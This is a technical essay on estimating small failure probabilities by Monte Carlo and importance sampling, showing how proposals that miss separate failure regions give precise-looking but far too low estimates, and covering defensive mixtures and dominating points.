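# Estimating the probability of rare failures when the failure regions are small and disconnected

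## How failure probabilities are estimated

Rare-event simulation is a branch of statistics and engineering that estimates very small probabilities by computer, such as the chance that an earthquake brings down a well-built tower, that a network drops a connection, or that a self-driving car crashes. Such events happen too rarely to count in the field, and models of them are usually too complicated to solve on paper. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) points out that even for the simplest vibrating system, a single mass on a spring under random shaking, no formula gives the chance that the motion passes a set limit within a set time.

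Engineers estimate failure probabilities by simulation. Because failures are rare, they bias the simulation toward failure and then correct the estimate for that bias. If a system can fail in several unrelated ways, a simulation biased toward one of them may never produce the others. The estimate is then too low, even though its stated error is often small.

### The failure probability as an integral

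Let x stand for everything uncertain about a system, and let f(x) be the probability density of x. For a building in an earthquake, x might list the ground acceleration at each of several thousand instants, together with the uncertain stiffness of the frame. Some values of x make the system fail. They form the failure region, and the failure probability P is the amount of probability that f places on it:

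P = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

The indicator I(x) equals 1 if x lies in the failure region and 0 otherwise. P is therefore also the average value of I(x) when x follows f, and every sampling method below relies on this fact.

A limit state function g(x) defines the failure region. It is positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails. If a floor is allowed to sway up to 10 centimetres and x makes it sway by 7, then g(x) could be 3. Evaluating g once may take a full simulation of the structure, and the number of evaluations limits every method.

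Engineers usually start by transforming the inputs to standard normal space, where they are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single input, the transformation matches percentiles, so a value at the 99th percentile of its own distribution moves to the 99th percentile of the Gaussian, about 2.33. For several dependent inputs, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, name two standard methods. The Rosenblatt transformation needs the full joint distribution, while the Nataf model approximates it from the inputs' separate distributions and their correlations. An exact transformation leaves P unchanged, and a continuous, reversible one also preserves the number of separate pieces in the failure region.

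In standard normal space, the probability density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls off as exp(−distance²/2), so the failure point nearest the origin (the design point) is the most likely failure point.

### Plain Monte Carlo and its cost

Plain Monte Carlo is the most direct way to estimate P. It draws N inputs independently from f, simulates the system for each, and divides the number of failures by N. A run here means one whole batch of N draws, which gives one estimate.

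Its error follows in a few lines. Each draw contributes I, which is 0 or 1, with mean P. Since I² = I, the mean of I² is also P, and the variance of one draw is P − P², or P(1 − P). The draws are independent, so the average of N of them has variance P(1 − P)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation:

√(P(1 − P)/N) / P = √((1 − P)/(NP))

When P is small, this is almost exactly 1/√(NP), where NP is the expected number of failures in the run. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. For P = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ simulations. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* (Biondini, 2015) gives the same figure for this case. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need 190 years.

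An advantage of plain Monte Carlo is that its accuracy depends only on the number of samples N and the failure probability P, not on the number of inputs or the shape of the failure region. Beck and Zuev remark that even a fractal region would not reduce its accuracy. Splitting the region into separate pieces doesn't matter either, since a piece that holds 30% of the failure probability will supply about 30 of every 100 failures sampled. Missed regions become a special problem only with methods that try to estimate rare failures from fewer samples.

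A run with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure probability P, although the formula for the coefficient of variation can't be used because the estimate is zero. The probability that N independent draws are all safe is (1 − P)ᴺ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of P at which this probability falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms of (1 − P)ᴺ = 0.05 gives N ln(1 − P) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − P) ≈ −P for small P, the limit is P ≈ 3/N. For a million safe draws, the upper limit is therefore about three in a million at 95% confidence.

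*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the first discussion of the rule of three in medicine to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and warns against reading "zero events" as proof of safety. The warning also applies in engineering. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) compares 200 simulated pendulum trajectories from a control problem. Those from plain Monte Carlo included no failures, while those from a proposal trained to produce failures included several kinds. By the rule of three, 200 safe trajectories would rule out only failure probabilities above 1.5%.

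The 3/N rule also assumes independent draws from f itself. If the simulation was steered, the rule gives no valid bound on the failure probability, even after a million safe draws, because the steering may have moved the draws away from the failures.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces f with another density q, the proposal, which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral changes nothing:

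P = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) f(x)/q(x) when x follows q. To estimate it, one draws N inputs from q, gives each the weight w = f/q, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N. An input that q produces a thousand times as often as f does gets a weight of one thousandth. By the identity, each term has expected value P, so their average does too, and the estimator is unbiased. This requires q to be positive wherever a failure is possible under f, because otherwise the estimate leaves out part of the integral.

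The probability of at least 85 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Biondini simulated 100,000 sequences of fair tosses and saw none with more than 75 heads. If the simulated coin instead lands heads with probability 0.85, each head contributes a factor of 0.5/0.85 to the sequence's weight and each tail a factor of 0.5/0.15, so a sequence with exactly 85 heads has a weight of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹². Estimating the probability with an error of 10% takes a few hundred sequences with this coin and more than 10¹⁴ with a fair one.

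Which proposal is best? The variance of the estimator is the average of I w² under q, minus P², all divided by N. It vanishes if every draw is a failure and every weight is the same, and exactly one density achieves this, the original density restricted to the failure region and rescaled:

q*(x) = I(x) f(x) / P

Under q*, every draw has weight f/q* = P, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can use q* directly, because its formula contains the unknown P. Drawing from it would also require knowing where the failures are, or exploring the failure region with a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. But q* is still the target to approximate when choosing a practical proposal. If the failure region has several pieces, q* gives each piece probability in proportion to its share of P.

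### Failure in separate regions

Consider a system that fails if either of its two parts fails. In standard normal space, part A fails when its load u₁ reaches 4, and part B fails when its load u₂ reaches 4.2. The system's limit state function is the smaller of the two margins, g = min(4 − u₁, 4.2 − u₂), because the system fails when either margin reaches zero. If the system failed only when both parts did, g would be the larger margin. On a plot of u₂ against u₁, A's failures lie to the right of the vertical line u₁ = 4, and B's lie above the horizontal line u₂ = 4.2.

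These two areas share the far corner, where both parts fail at once, but that corner holds only about one hundred-thousandth of the failure probability, so a simulation of ordinary size will not cross from one area to the other through it. Kinnear and DiazDelaO informally define regions as separate in this practical sense, meaning that a Markov chain that samples q* and starts in one of them will very probably stay there. Completely separate regions are also common. For example, a mast with a cable on each side may fall in a strong east wind or a strong west wind, while all the winds in between are harmless.

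Failures in part A have probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and failures in part B have probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so P is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The importance sampling estimate is also a sum of two terms: the total weight of the failures drawn from A divided by N, and the same for B. If a run draws nothing from B, the second term is zero, but the first still has an expected value very close to A's probability.[^1] The estimate is then about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by B's share of P, or 30%. More draws from the same part of the map bring the estimate closer to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ rather than to P.

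Beck and Zuev measured this effect by adding random forcing to three differential equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of fluid convection. The system failed if the solution left an ellipsoid that it never leaves without the forcing. They plotted versions with two and three inputs and saw two well-separated failure regions, roughly mirror images of each other through the origin. For a version with ten inputs, they compared plain Monte Carlo with three proposals, using 100 independent runs of each. To place two of the proposals, they drew 1,000 inputs from the original density and kept the failure nearest the origin.

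| Method | Mean estimate | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 17% |
| Two Gaussians, at a random failure point and its mirror image | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 132.4% |
| Two Gaussians, at the nearest failure found and its mirror image | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.3% |
| One Gaussian, at the nearest failure found | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.5% |

The last row has the smallest coefficient of variation, 5.5%, but its estimate is wrong by almost half. Beck and Zuev call the 5.5% "very misleading". It measures the scatter among 100 separate runs, which all failed in the same way, so repetition, the usual safeguard, did not expose the error. Beck and Zuev could recognise it because a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻³ is large enough to check with plain Monte Carlo. At 10⁻⁶, the computation for that check would hardly be feasible.

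### Unbiased estimates and single runs

A Gaussian proposal has positive density everywhere, so the one-sided estimator in the last row is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the full failure probability. Yet its average over 100 runs was about half that probability.

In the two-part system, suppose the proposal is a standard Gaussian centred at u₁ = 4, the edge of A's region, and each run has 10,000 draws. A typical run gives an estimate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 2%, although the true value is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate is about 30% too low because it misses most of B's probability, which lies where u₁ is below about 1. The proposal produces a failure there about once in 55 million draws, or in one run out of 5,500. If that failure has u₁ = 0, its weight is nearly 3,000, which raises the run's estimate to 0.3, several thousand times the true value. Over many thousands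 of runs, these rare overestimates and the usual underestimates average out to the true value, but an engineer who has only one run, or perhaps ten, will probably see only underestimates.

About one run in eight contains a draw in B, but that draw usually has u₁ near 4, where the weight is around 0.0003, so it barely changes the estimate.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for an estimate's relative error to approach zero as problems grow rarer or larger. The weight of a failure drawn at random as it would occur under f, divided by P, must become negligible compared with N. For plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so the condition is that NP grows without limit. For a B failure with u₁ = 0 the ratio is about 66 million, so 10,000 draws are far too few. A simpler requirement is that some draws land in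 the failure region. If each draw does so with probability r, the estimate is exactly zero with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The same formula gives the chance of missing any single region when r is the probability that the proposal places there.

Importance sampling runs are commonly stopped when the variance estimated from the same draws is small. A small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which this test will probably declare success. Some problems need more draws than that, so the test can pass before the estimate has converged. The proof allows impractically large sample sizes, so it shows that the test is unsound in principle more than that it fails in practice. However, the paper also shows the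 test failing on a binomial example with up to a million draws.

One proposed check on an importance sampling estimate is the share of the total weight that comes from the largest single weight. The paper that proposes this check also gives a counterexample. Half of the target probability is on one point among a great many, the rest is spread evenly, and the sampling distribution is uniform. Until a run draws that one point, every weight equals exactly ½, so the run passes the check even though its estimate is half the correct value.

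Sometimes a method finds a failure region in some runs and not in others, so repeating the runs at least reveals the problem. Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran sequential importance sampling, which moves a population of samples toward failure in stages, 100 times on a test function with two failure regions. The estimates formed two peaks, one for runs that reached the dominant region and one for runs that did not. They note that the mean of all 100 estimates may be acceptable, but that the spread makes the method impractical.

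How much a missed region matters depends on its share of the failure probability P. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a relative error above δ by the variance of one draw divided by Nδ²P², where N is the number of draws. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that one improbable draw with a huge weight can make this bound useless, even though nearly every run of moderate size gives an estimate close to P, provided that the neglected region holds a negligible part of the probability. They still consider it safer to cover every important region where feasible, because one cannot tell from the estimate alone whether an omission is negligible or serious.

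[^1]: Given that no draw lands in B, the expected value is A's probability divided by 1 − r, where r is the chance that a single draw lands in B. When a run is likely to miss B, both r and the correction are tiny.

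## A two-sided Gaussian tail: an estimate that looks precise and is far too low

Even a problem with one Gaussian input can produce an estimate that is 83% too low with a reported error of 2%. Suppose X is the temperature of an electronic component, measured in standard deviations from its average, and follows the standard normal distribution. The component fails if it gets too hot (X ≥ c) or too cold (X ≤ −kc). If k is below 1, the cold limit is nearer the average and cold failures are more common. An engineer who knows only about overheating might choose a Gaussian proposal with its mean at the hot limit c and variance 1. About half of its draws would be failures, so the proposal would appear to work well.

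Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) analysed the mathematics of this case (without the component) for k between 0 and 3 in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They were working on safety tests for driving algorithms, and wanted an example of a simulation that misses a failure region without any sign of it in the output.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns the relative variance, which is the variance of one weighted draw divided by P². Dividing it by N and taking the square root gives the coefficient of variation of the estimate. Arief and colleagues prove two results about what happens as c increases and failures become rarer:

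- The true relative variance grows exponentially.
- If N grows faster than c, but only as a power of it, the estimate will very probably be close to P(X ≥ c), the probability of hot failures alone. The relative variance measured from the draws will be roughly proportional to c.

Both can be read off one calculation. The weight of a draw x is w(x) = exp(c²/2 − cx). The mean square of a weighted draw is the integral of w²q over the failure region, and since wq = f, this equals the integral of wf. Completing the square gives w(x)f(x) = exp(c²) f(x + c), so

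mean square = exp(c²) Φ̄(2c) + exp(c²) Φ̄((k − 1)c)

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The first term comes from hot failures and the second from cold ones.

The hot term is small because Φ̄(2c) shrinks roughly like exp(−2c²). Dividing the term by the square of the hot probability gives about 1.25c, which explains the slow growth in the second result. When k is below 1, Φ̄((k − 1)c) is more than ½, so the cold term exceeds ½ exp(c²) even though P is tiny. When k is above 1, the ratio of the cold term to P² behaves roughly like exp(c²[2 − (k − 1)²/2]), which grows with c only while k is below 3, hence the theorem's upper limit on k.

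### The numbers for a hot limit of 4

Let c = 4 and k = 0.9, so the cold limit is −3.6. Hot failures have probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and cold failures 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

| | True value | Typical run of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Relative variance of one draw | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 |
| Coefficient of variation of the estimate | 13 million % | 2.1% |

The run's 95% confidence interval goes from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The true value lies about 237 standard errors above the estimate.

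A draw reaches the cold region only if it falls at least 7.6 standard deviations below the proposal's mean, which happens with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. About one run in seven billion contains such a draw. The draw's weight is at least exp(22.4), or 5.3 billion, so that run's estimate of the failure probability would be more than 500,000. The estimator is unbiased only because its expected value includes these rare, enormous estimates.

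The size of the error depends on k. With k = 1 the two regions are equally likely and the estimate is half of what it should be, while with k = 1.1 it is 15% too low. With k = 2 the cold region accounts for only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the failure probability, so the estimate is practically correct, yet the true relative variance is still about 3 × 10¹¹. Even an engineer who knew the true variance couldn't tell from it whether omitting the cold region mattered. Bai and colleagues raised this objection to judging estimators by their variance.

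### Why the usual checks pass

The sample variance is computed from the same 10,000 draws as the estimate, so it also leaves out the cold term. Every hot failure has a weight between 0 and exp(−8), or 0.00034, so the variance of these weights is modest. A million draws would reduce the reported error to 0.2% without improving the estimate.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, warned that standard errors from importance sampling can be untrustworthy even in large samples, and listed three further checks. The average weight should be close to 1, a few terms should not dominate the sum of squares behind the standard error, and the effective sample size should be reasonably large. The effective sample size is

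(Σw)² / Σw²

It equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates.

The effective sample size, computed from the failures alone, is about 1,800 out of some 5,000 failures. The largest weight makes up about 0.1% of the total, well below the 1% threshold that Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest for their own check. Both figures look reassuring, but they describe only the weights that occurred in this run. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the theoretical counterpart of the effective sample size, which depends on the chi-square divergence between the target and the proposal. If the target is the ideal density q*, that divergence is exactly the true relative variance, 1.6 × 10¹⁴. By this measure, the 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of one draw from q*.

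If the engineer includes the safe draws, however, the average weight in a typical run is around 0.5 instead of 1, and the effective sample size is only about 10, because the few draws that land near zero have weights in the hundreds or thousands. Both figures look alarming, but an engineer would have good reason to ignore them. They depend only on f and the proposal, and would be the same for a component that could fail only by overheating, for which the estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is correct to about 2%. Hesterberg also notes that when the goal is a small probability, the weights of draws outside the event don't affect the estimate.

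Repeating the run doesn't reveal the error here, just as it didn't in Beck and Zuev's Lorenz example. The chance that any of 100 runs contains a cold failure is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The estimates will differ by about 2%, which matches their standard errors. We would need 47 trillion draws to have an even chance of seeing a cold failure.

### How many draws would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general formula for the sample size that importance sampling needs. For a rare event, the required size is roughly exp(L), where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from q*. L equals the average of log(w/P) over failures as they would occur under f.

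If overheating were the only way to fail, L would be 1.5 and exp(L) about 4, so this proposal would need very few draws. With both kinds of failure, L is 26.6 and exp(L) is about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The missed region therefore raises the number of draws the formula gives, but it is still too few, since a run of that size has only a 0.5% chance of containing a cold failure.

The discrepancy comes from averaging. log(w/P) is typically near 0 for hot failures and near 32 for cold ones. Hot failures are 17% of the total and cold ones 83%, so the average is 26.6, which is typical of neither group. The theorem still holds, because its bounds include a margin that has to exceed the spread of log(w/P), which is very wide here. The exact condition from Beh and colleagues avoids the averaging by comparing N with w/P directly. At the cold limit w/P is 2.8 × 10¹³, and it rises further out, so N has to be well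 above that.

Beh and colleagues also show that sampling many failures does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The engineer's run has about 5,000 of them.

None of these sample sizes is known in advance. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that computing the divergence requires detailed knowledge of the target, and that people use importance sampling because they lack this knowledge. They also suspect that estimating the divergence from the draws would fail in much the same way as estimating the variance.

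### The defensive mixture

Hesterberg proposed a simple protection against badly placed proposals. A defensive mixture takes a fraction λ of the draws from the original density f and the rest from the chosen proposal q₀:

q(x) = λf(x) + (1 − λ)q₀(x)

Since q is never smaller than λf, the weight f/q can never exceed 1/λ. The weights use the density of the whole mixture, whichever part a draw came from. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, state the resulting bound on the variance of one weighted draw:

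variance ≤ (1/λ) [P(1 − P) + (1 − λ)P²]

For a rare event the second term is negligible, so the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of plain Monte Carlo.

For the component, a mixture with λ = 0.1 caps the weights at 10. It also raises the probability that a draw reaches the cold region from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, but 10,000 draws still produce only 0.16 cold failures on average. About 85% of runs contain none and give the same estimate as before, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a reported error of 2.3%. If a run contains one cold failure, that failure's weight of 10 adds 10/10,000 to the estimate, raising it to 1.0 × 10⁻³, about five times the true value.

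The table shows how the choice of λ affects a run of 10,000 draws. The first row is the original proposal and the last is plain Monte Carlo.

| Fraction λ from f | Runs with no cold failure | Mean estimate in runs with exactly one | True coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all but 1 in 7 billion | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 13 million % |
| 0.1 | 85% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 209% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 93% |
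| 1 | 20% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 72% |

Plain Monte Carlo does best here because most of the failure probability lies where draws from q₀ never land, and each draw from q₀ leaves one fewer from f. Someone who knew about the cold limit could add a second proposal centred on it and do far better than any row of the table. Splitting the 10,000 draws equally between the two proposals gives a true coefficient of variation of about 2.5%.

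The mixture has advantages over q₀ alone. A cold failure no longer produces an impossible estimate. In a run that contains one, the estimated error is about 97% and the effective sample size falls from around 1,600 to 1. The engineer will notice, and can look at the draw to see that the component also fails in the cold. A run without a cold failure is also informative. Its 1,000 draws from f are an ordinary Monte Carlo sample, so by the rule of three the probability of cold failure is below 3/1,000 with 95% confidence. This limit is valid, unlike the run's confidence interval, but it is almost a hundred times the estimate. Lowering it to 10⁻⁶ would take three million draws from f, as many as plain Monte Carlo would need.

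Hesterberg generally used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and advised larger ones when q₀ approximates the ideal density poorly. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for proposals learned from data. One term in its bound is proportional to the square root of the learned density's error and grows as the defensive fraction shrinks. Another term grows with the fraction. Neither result helps an engineer who thinks q₀ is good because half of its draws are failures.

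### Mixtures of several proposals

A defensive mixture can also have a much larger variance than its best part would have given alone, because some of the draws come from worse parts. *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000) addresses this by adding control variates, which are quantities with known averages whose sampling errors are used to correct the estimate. Each density in the mixture provides one, because it integrates to 1. Hera He and Art Owen prove that with the best coefficients on the control variates, the variance is no larger than it would be using only the best part's share of the draws, however bad the other parts are.

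The guarantee is relative to the proposals on the list. For the component with λ = 0.1, the list contains f and the Gaussian at the hot limit, and f is much better for estimating the full failure probability. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore only that of 1,000 plain Monte Carlo draws, a coefficient of variation of 229%.

Using knowledge of the system to choose the proposals in the list brings larger gains. Hesterberg developed his method for an electric utility that had to decide how much oil to stock for the winter. In a simplified three-month version of the model, the probability of a shortage was about 0.003. A shortage could build up in any one or more of December, January and February, which makes seven cases. He compared two designs that each took half of their draws from f. With a single proposal for the other half, the simulation was about 26 times as efficient as plain Monte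 Carlo at estimating the average cost of shortages. With seven proposals, one per combination of months, it was more than 200 times as efficient. He also noted that without the defensive draws from f, the weights could be unbounded within the shortage region, and that this might never show in the observed weights, because a run might contain no draws from the neglected part.

He and Owen tested mixtures on a problem with three Gaussian inputs and eight separate failure regions, one in each corner. Each region was a sixteenth as probable as the one before, and their total probability was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The mixture had 109 parts: Gaussians of twelve different widths at each corner and at the origin, plus the original density. Sampling all the parts equally reduced the variance 65-fold compared with plain Monte Carlo. Using 10,000 preliminary draws to choose better proportions raised the reduction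 to 1,664-fold, and control variates added almost nothing. He and Owen could use the preliminary draws to shift sampling toward the corners that mattered because the mixture already covered all eight. They assumed that the user had some idea of where the failures were and needed to find only the right widths and proportions.

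## Sums of random variables: aiming at only the most likely way to fail

In the two-sided tail example, the engineer aimed at the less likely way to fail because nobody had mentioned the more likely one. The standard theory for sums of random variables, such as an insurer's total claims or the traffic arriving at a network switch, recommends aiming at the most likely way to fail. If the sum can also fail in a second, less likely way, the proposal distribution doesn't target it. Work from 1997 showed that the variance of the estimate can then be enormous or even infinite. According to a later reply, the estimate may still be accurate.

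### Exponential tilting and the rate function

Let S be the sum of n independent terms with the same density f, and suppose the system fails if the average S/n reaches a level a above its mean. Exponential tilting multiplies the density of each term by exp(θy) and rescales it:

f_θ(y) = exp(θy − Λ(θ)) f(y), where Λ(θ) = log E[exp(θY)]

A positive θ makes large values more common. Tilting a Gaussian with variance 1 moves its mean by θ and changes nothing else. Tilting a coin toss changes the probability of heads, so Biondini's coin that lands heads 85% of the time is also exponentially tilted. The mean of a tilted term is Λ′(θ), the derivative of Λ. The usual choice is the θ for which this mean equals a, so that about half of the simulated sums are failures.

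A simulated sum has weight exp(nΛ(θ) − θS). Every failure has S ≥ an, so its weight is at most exp(−nI(a)), where

I(a) = θa − Λ(θ)

I is the rate function. For Gaussian terms with variance 1, it is half the squared distance from the mean. The failure probability P is the expected value of a weighted draw, so P can't exceed exp(−nI(a)) either. By large-deviations theory, P shrinks at exactly this exponential rate as n increases. When the failure region contains many points, the one with the smallest rate is the most likely, and it alone determines the exponential rate of P.

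The mean square of a weighted draw is at most exp(−2nI(a)), so it shrinks at the same exponential rate as P². Researchers call such a proposal asymptotically efficient, meaning that the logarithm of the mean square divided by log P approaches 2. The limit can't be higher because a mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean. The number of draws needed for a 10% error then grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, whereas for plain Monte Carlo it grows like exp(nI(a)).

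### Dominating points

The bound on the weights holds only for failures with S ≥ an. To extend it to failure regions of other shapes, let each term be a vector and let x be the average S/n. Take a point aᵢ on the edge of the failure region, and let sᵢ be the tilt that moves the mean to aᵢ. The half-space of aᵢ is the set of all x with sᵢ·(x − aᵢ) ≥ 0. In standard normal space, this is everything on or beyond the plane through aᵢ perpendicular to the line from the origin to aᵢ. Several such points are dominating points if their half-spaces together cover the failure region and removing any of the points would leave part of it uncovered.

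Bai and colleagues trace this approach to Sadowsky and Bucklew (1990). The proposal is a mixture that takes a fraction αᵢ of its draws from the tilt toward aᵢ. Its density is at least αᵢ times the density of that one part, so the weight satisfies, for every i,

w(x) ≤ (1/αᵢ) exp(−nI(aᵢ)) exp(−n sᵢ·(x − aᵢ))

Any failure x lies in at least one of the half-spaces, and the last factor is at most 1 for the corresponding i. So no failure has a weight greater than the largest exp(−nI(aᵢ))/αᵢ, and the mixture is asymptotically efficient. If the mixture omits a dominating point, some failures lie outside all the remaining half-spaces. The last exponent is positive for these failures, and their weights can grow exponentially with n.

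### Three ways for the variance to go wrong

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, studied events that can occur in more than one way. In one of their problems, the system fails if |S| ≥ an, so the sum can be too high or too low. The dominating points are a and −a. If high sums are the more likely failures, the simple recipe tilts the sampling distribution toward a and rarely samples sums that are too low.

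They showed that the variance of such estimators can shrink more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. Gaussian terms with mean 1 and variance 1 are enough to produce the first two outcomes. Write b for a − 1. High sums contribute a part to the mean square that changes like exp(−b²n), and low sums contribute a part that changes like exp((b² − 2)n). The larger exponent decides:

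| Level a | Mean square, plain Monte Carlo | Mean square, tilted toward a | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | exp(−0.13n) | exp(−0.25n) | asymptotically efficient |
| 2.1 | exp(−0.61n) | exp(−0.79n) | better than plain Monte Carlo, but not efficient |
| 2.3 | exp(−0.85n) | exp(−0.31n) | shrinks more slowly than plain Monte Carlo |
| 2.5 | exp(−1.13n) | exp(0.25n) | grows |

In the last row, the variance grows because of failures that hardly ever happen. With ten terms, low sums make up about 10⁻²² of the failure probability.

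Infinite variance requires a heavier tail. Glasserman and Wang used terms that are each a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable B with mean 1. For a = 2.5, the recipe gives θ = √2. A large B makes the sum very low. The density of B falls like exp(−B), while the weight rises like exp(1.41B). The mean square equals the average weight of failures under the original distribution, so it is infinite for every n. For a = 1.5, θ is only 0.62 and the mean square is finite, but it grows like exp(0.86n) and exceeds 10³⁷ at n = 100.

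Glasserman and Wang fix this by simulating the less likely failures separately. One set of draws, tilted toward a, estimates the probability of a high sum. An independent set, tilted toward −a, estimates the probability of a low sum, and the estimator adds the two results. Low sums in the first set don't count, so their huge weights don't affect the estimate. Both parts are asymptotically efficient, and so is their total.

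### An accurate estimate with an exploding variance

Bai and colleagues ran both estimators on the same problem with a = 1.5 and 10,000 samples. At n = 10, the single tilt gave 8.22 × 10⁻³ and the two-part estimator 8.29 × 10⁻³, each with a 95% interval of about ±3%. At n = 100, both gave 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁴, with intervals of ±6%. The single tilt did as well as the two-part estimator in this experiment, even though it is useless by the usual criterion because its true variance grows without limit.

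The huge variance again comes from draws that no realistic run contains. At n = 10, the proposal produces a low enough sum with probability below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so at most one run in 700,000 would include one. Such a draw would have a weight of at least six million and raise the estimated probability to more than 600. Bai and colleagues saw none in ten million draws. Unlike the cold failures in the two-sided tail, the low sums account for little of the failure probability, only 0.8% at n = 10 and a fraction of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at n = 100.

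From this they developed a criterion that doesn't use the variance. For a small probability ε, let δ be the level that the estimate's relative error exceeds with probability at most ε. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if δ approaches zero as failures become rarer, with a number of draws N that grows more slowly than any power of 1/P. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if δ only stays below 1.

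Their proof splits P into p₁, the part the proposal covers, and p₂, the part it neglects. Let r be the probability that a single draw lands in the neglected part. With probability at least 1 − Nr, none of the N draws lands there, and the run is then an ordinary, efficient estimate of p₁. The relative error comes from the sampling error in p₁ and the missing share p₂/P. An estimator is therefore strongly efficient if p₂/P and Nr both approach zero.

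For sums of light-tailed variables, both conditions hold when the rate function is strictly smaller at one dominating point than at all the others. If the gap between the smallest rate and the next is Δ, then p₂/P and r both shrink at least about as fast as exp(−nΔ). If several dominating points tie for the smallest rate, the proposal must include all of them but can omit the rest.

The guarantee for both N and the confidence interval fails if N is so large that the run is likely to reach the neglected region, because a single draw from that region can ruin the estimate. This limit is unusual, since more draws can normally only help. An estimator that covers every dominating point has no such limit.

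### How soon the neglected region becomes negligible

The theorem describes a limit, while an engineer has one system with one failure probability. Glasserman and Wang's example shows how far apart the two can be. For a = 1.5, the rates are 0.290 for high sums and 0.704 for low ones. For a = 2.5 they are 1.296 and 1.351, so high sums are still the more likely failures and the single tilt is still strongly probabilistically efficient. But the gap is only 0.055, and the share of low sums shrinks much more slowly:

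| Terms n | P for a = 1.5 | Share of low sums | P for a = 2.5 | Share of low sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻³ | 0.8% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 26% |
| 30 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0002% | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 11% |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 4% |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 0.25% |

Bai and colleagues estimated the shares for a = 1.5. The shares for a = 2.5 come from the standard approximation for the probability of each tail, exp(−nI)/(|θ|σ√(2πn)), where σ² is the variance of one tilted term. At n = 10, a direct calculation also gives 26%.

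With a = 2.5 and ten terms, a typical run of the single tilt therefore gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ when the true value is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The neglected share falls below 1% only at about 75 terms, where the failure probability is around 10⁻⁴⁴, too small to matter to most engineers. At the probabilities that do matter to them, an estimator with strong probabilistic efficiency can still be off by a quarter.

As with the two-sided tail, knowing the true variance would not help in deciding whether omitting the low sums matters. For a = 2.5, the variance is infinite both at n = 10, where the omission matters, and at n = 100, where it hardly does.

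### A random walk that crosses a level

Bai and colleagues also tested a problem with ten dominating points. A random walk takes ten Gaussian steps, each slightly negatively correlated with the others, and fails if it is above a fixed level after any step. Each step has one dominating point. The walk is most likely to fail by being above the level after the last step, since it has then had the most time to get there.

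They estimated the failure probability with mixtures of one to ten tilts, again using 10,000 draws. For the smallest step size, the estimate was 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with one tilt and 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with all ten. The 95% interval was wider with ten tilts (±12%) than with one (±6%), because most draws from the full mixture go to unlikely failures.

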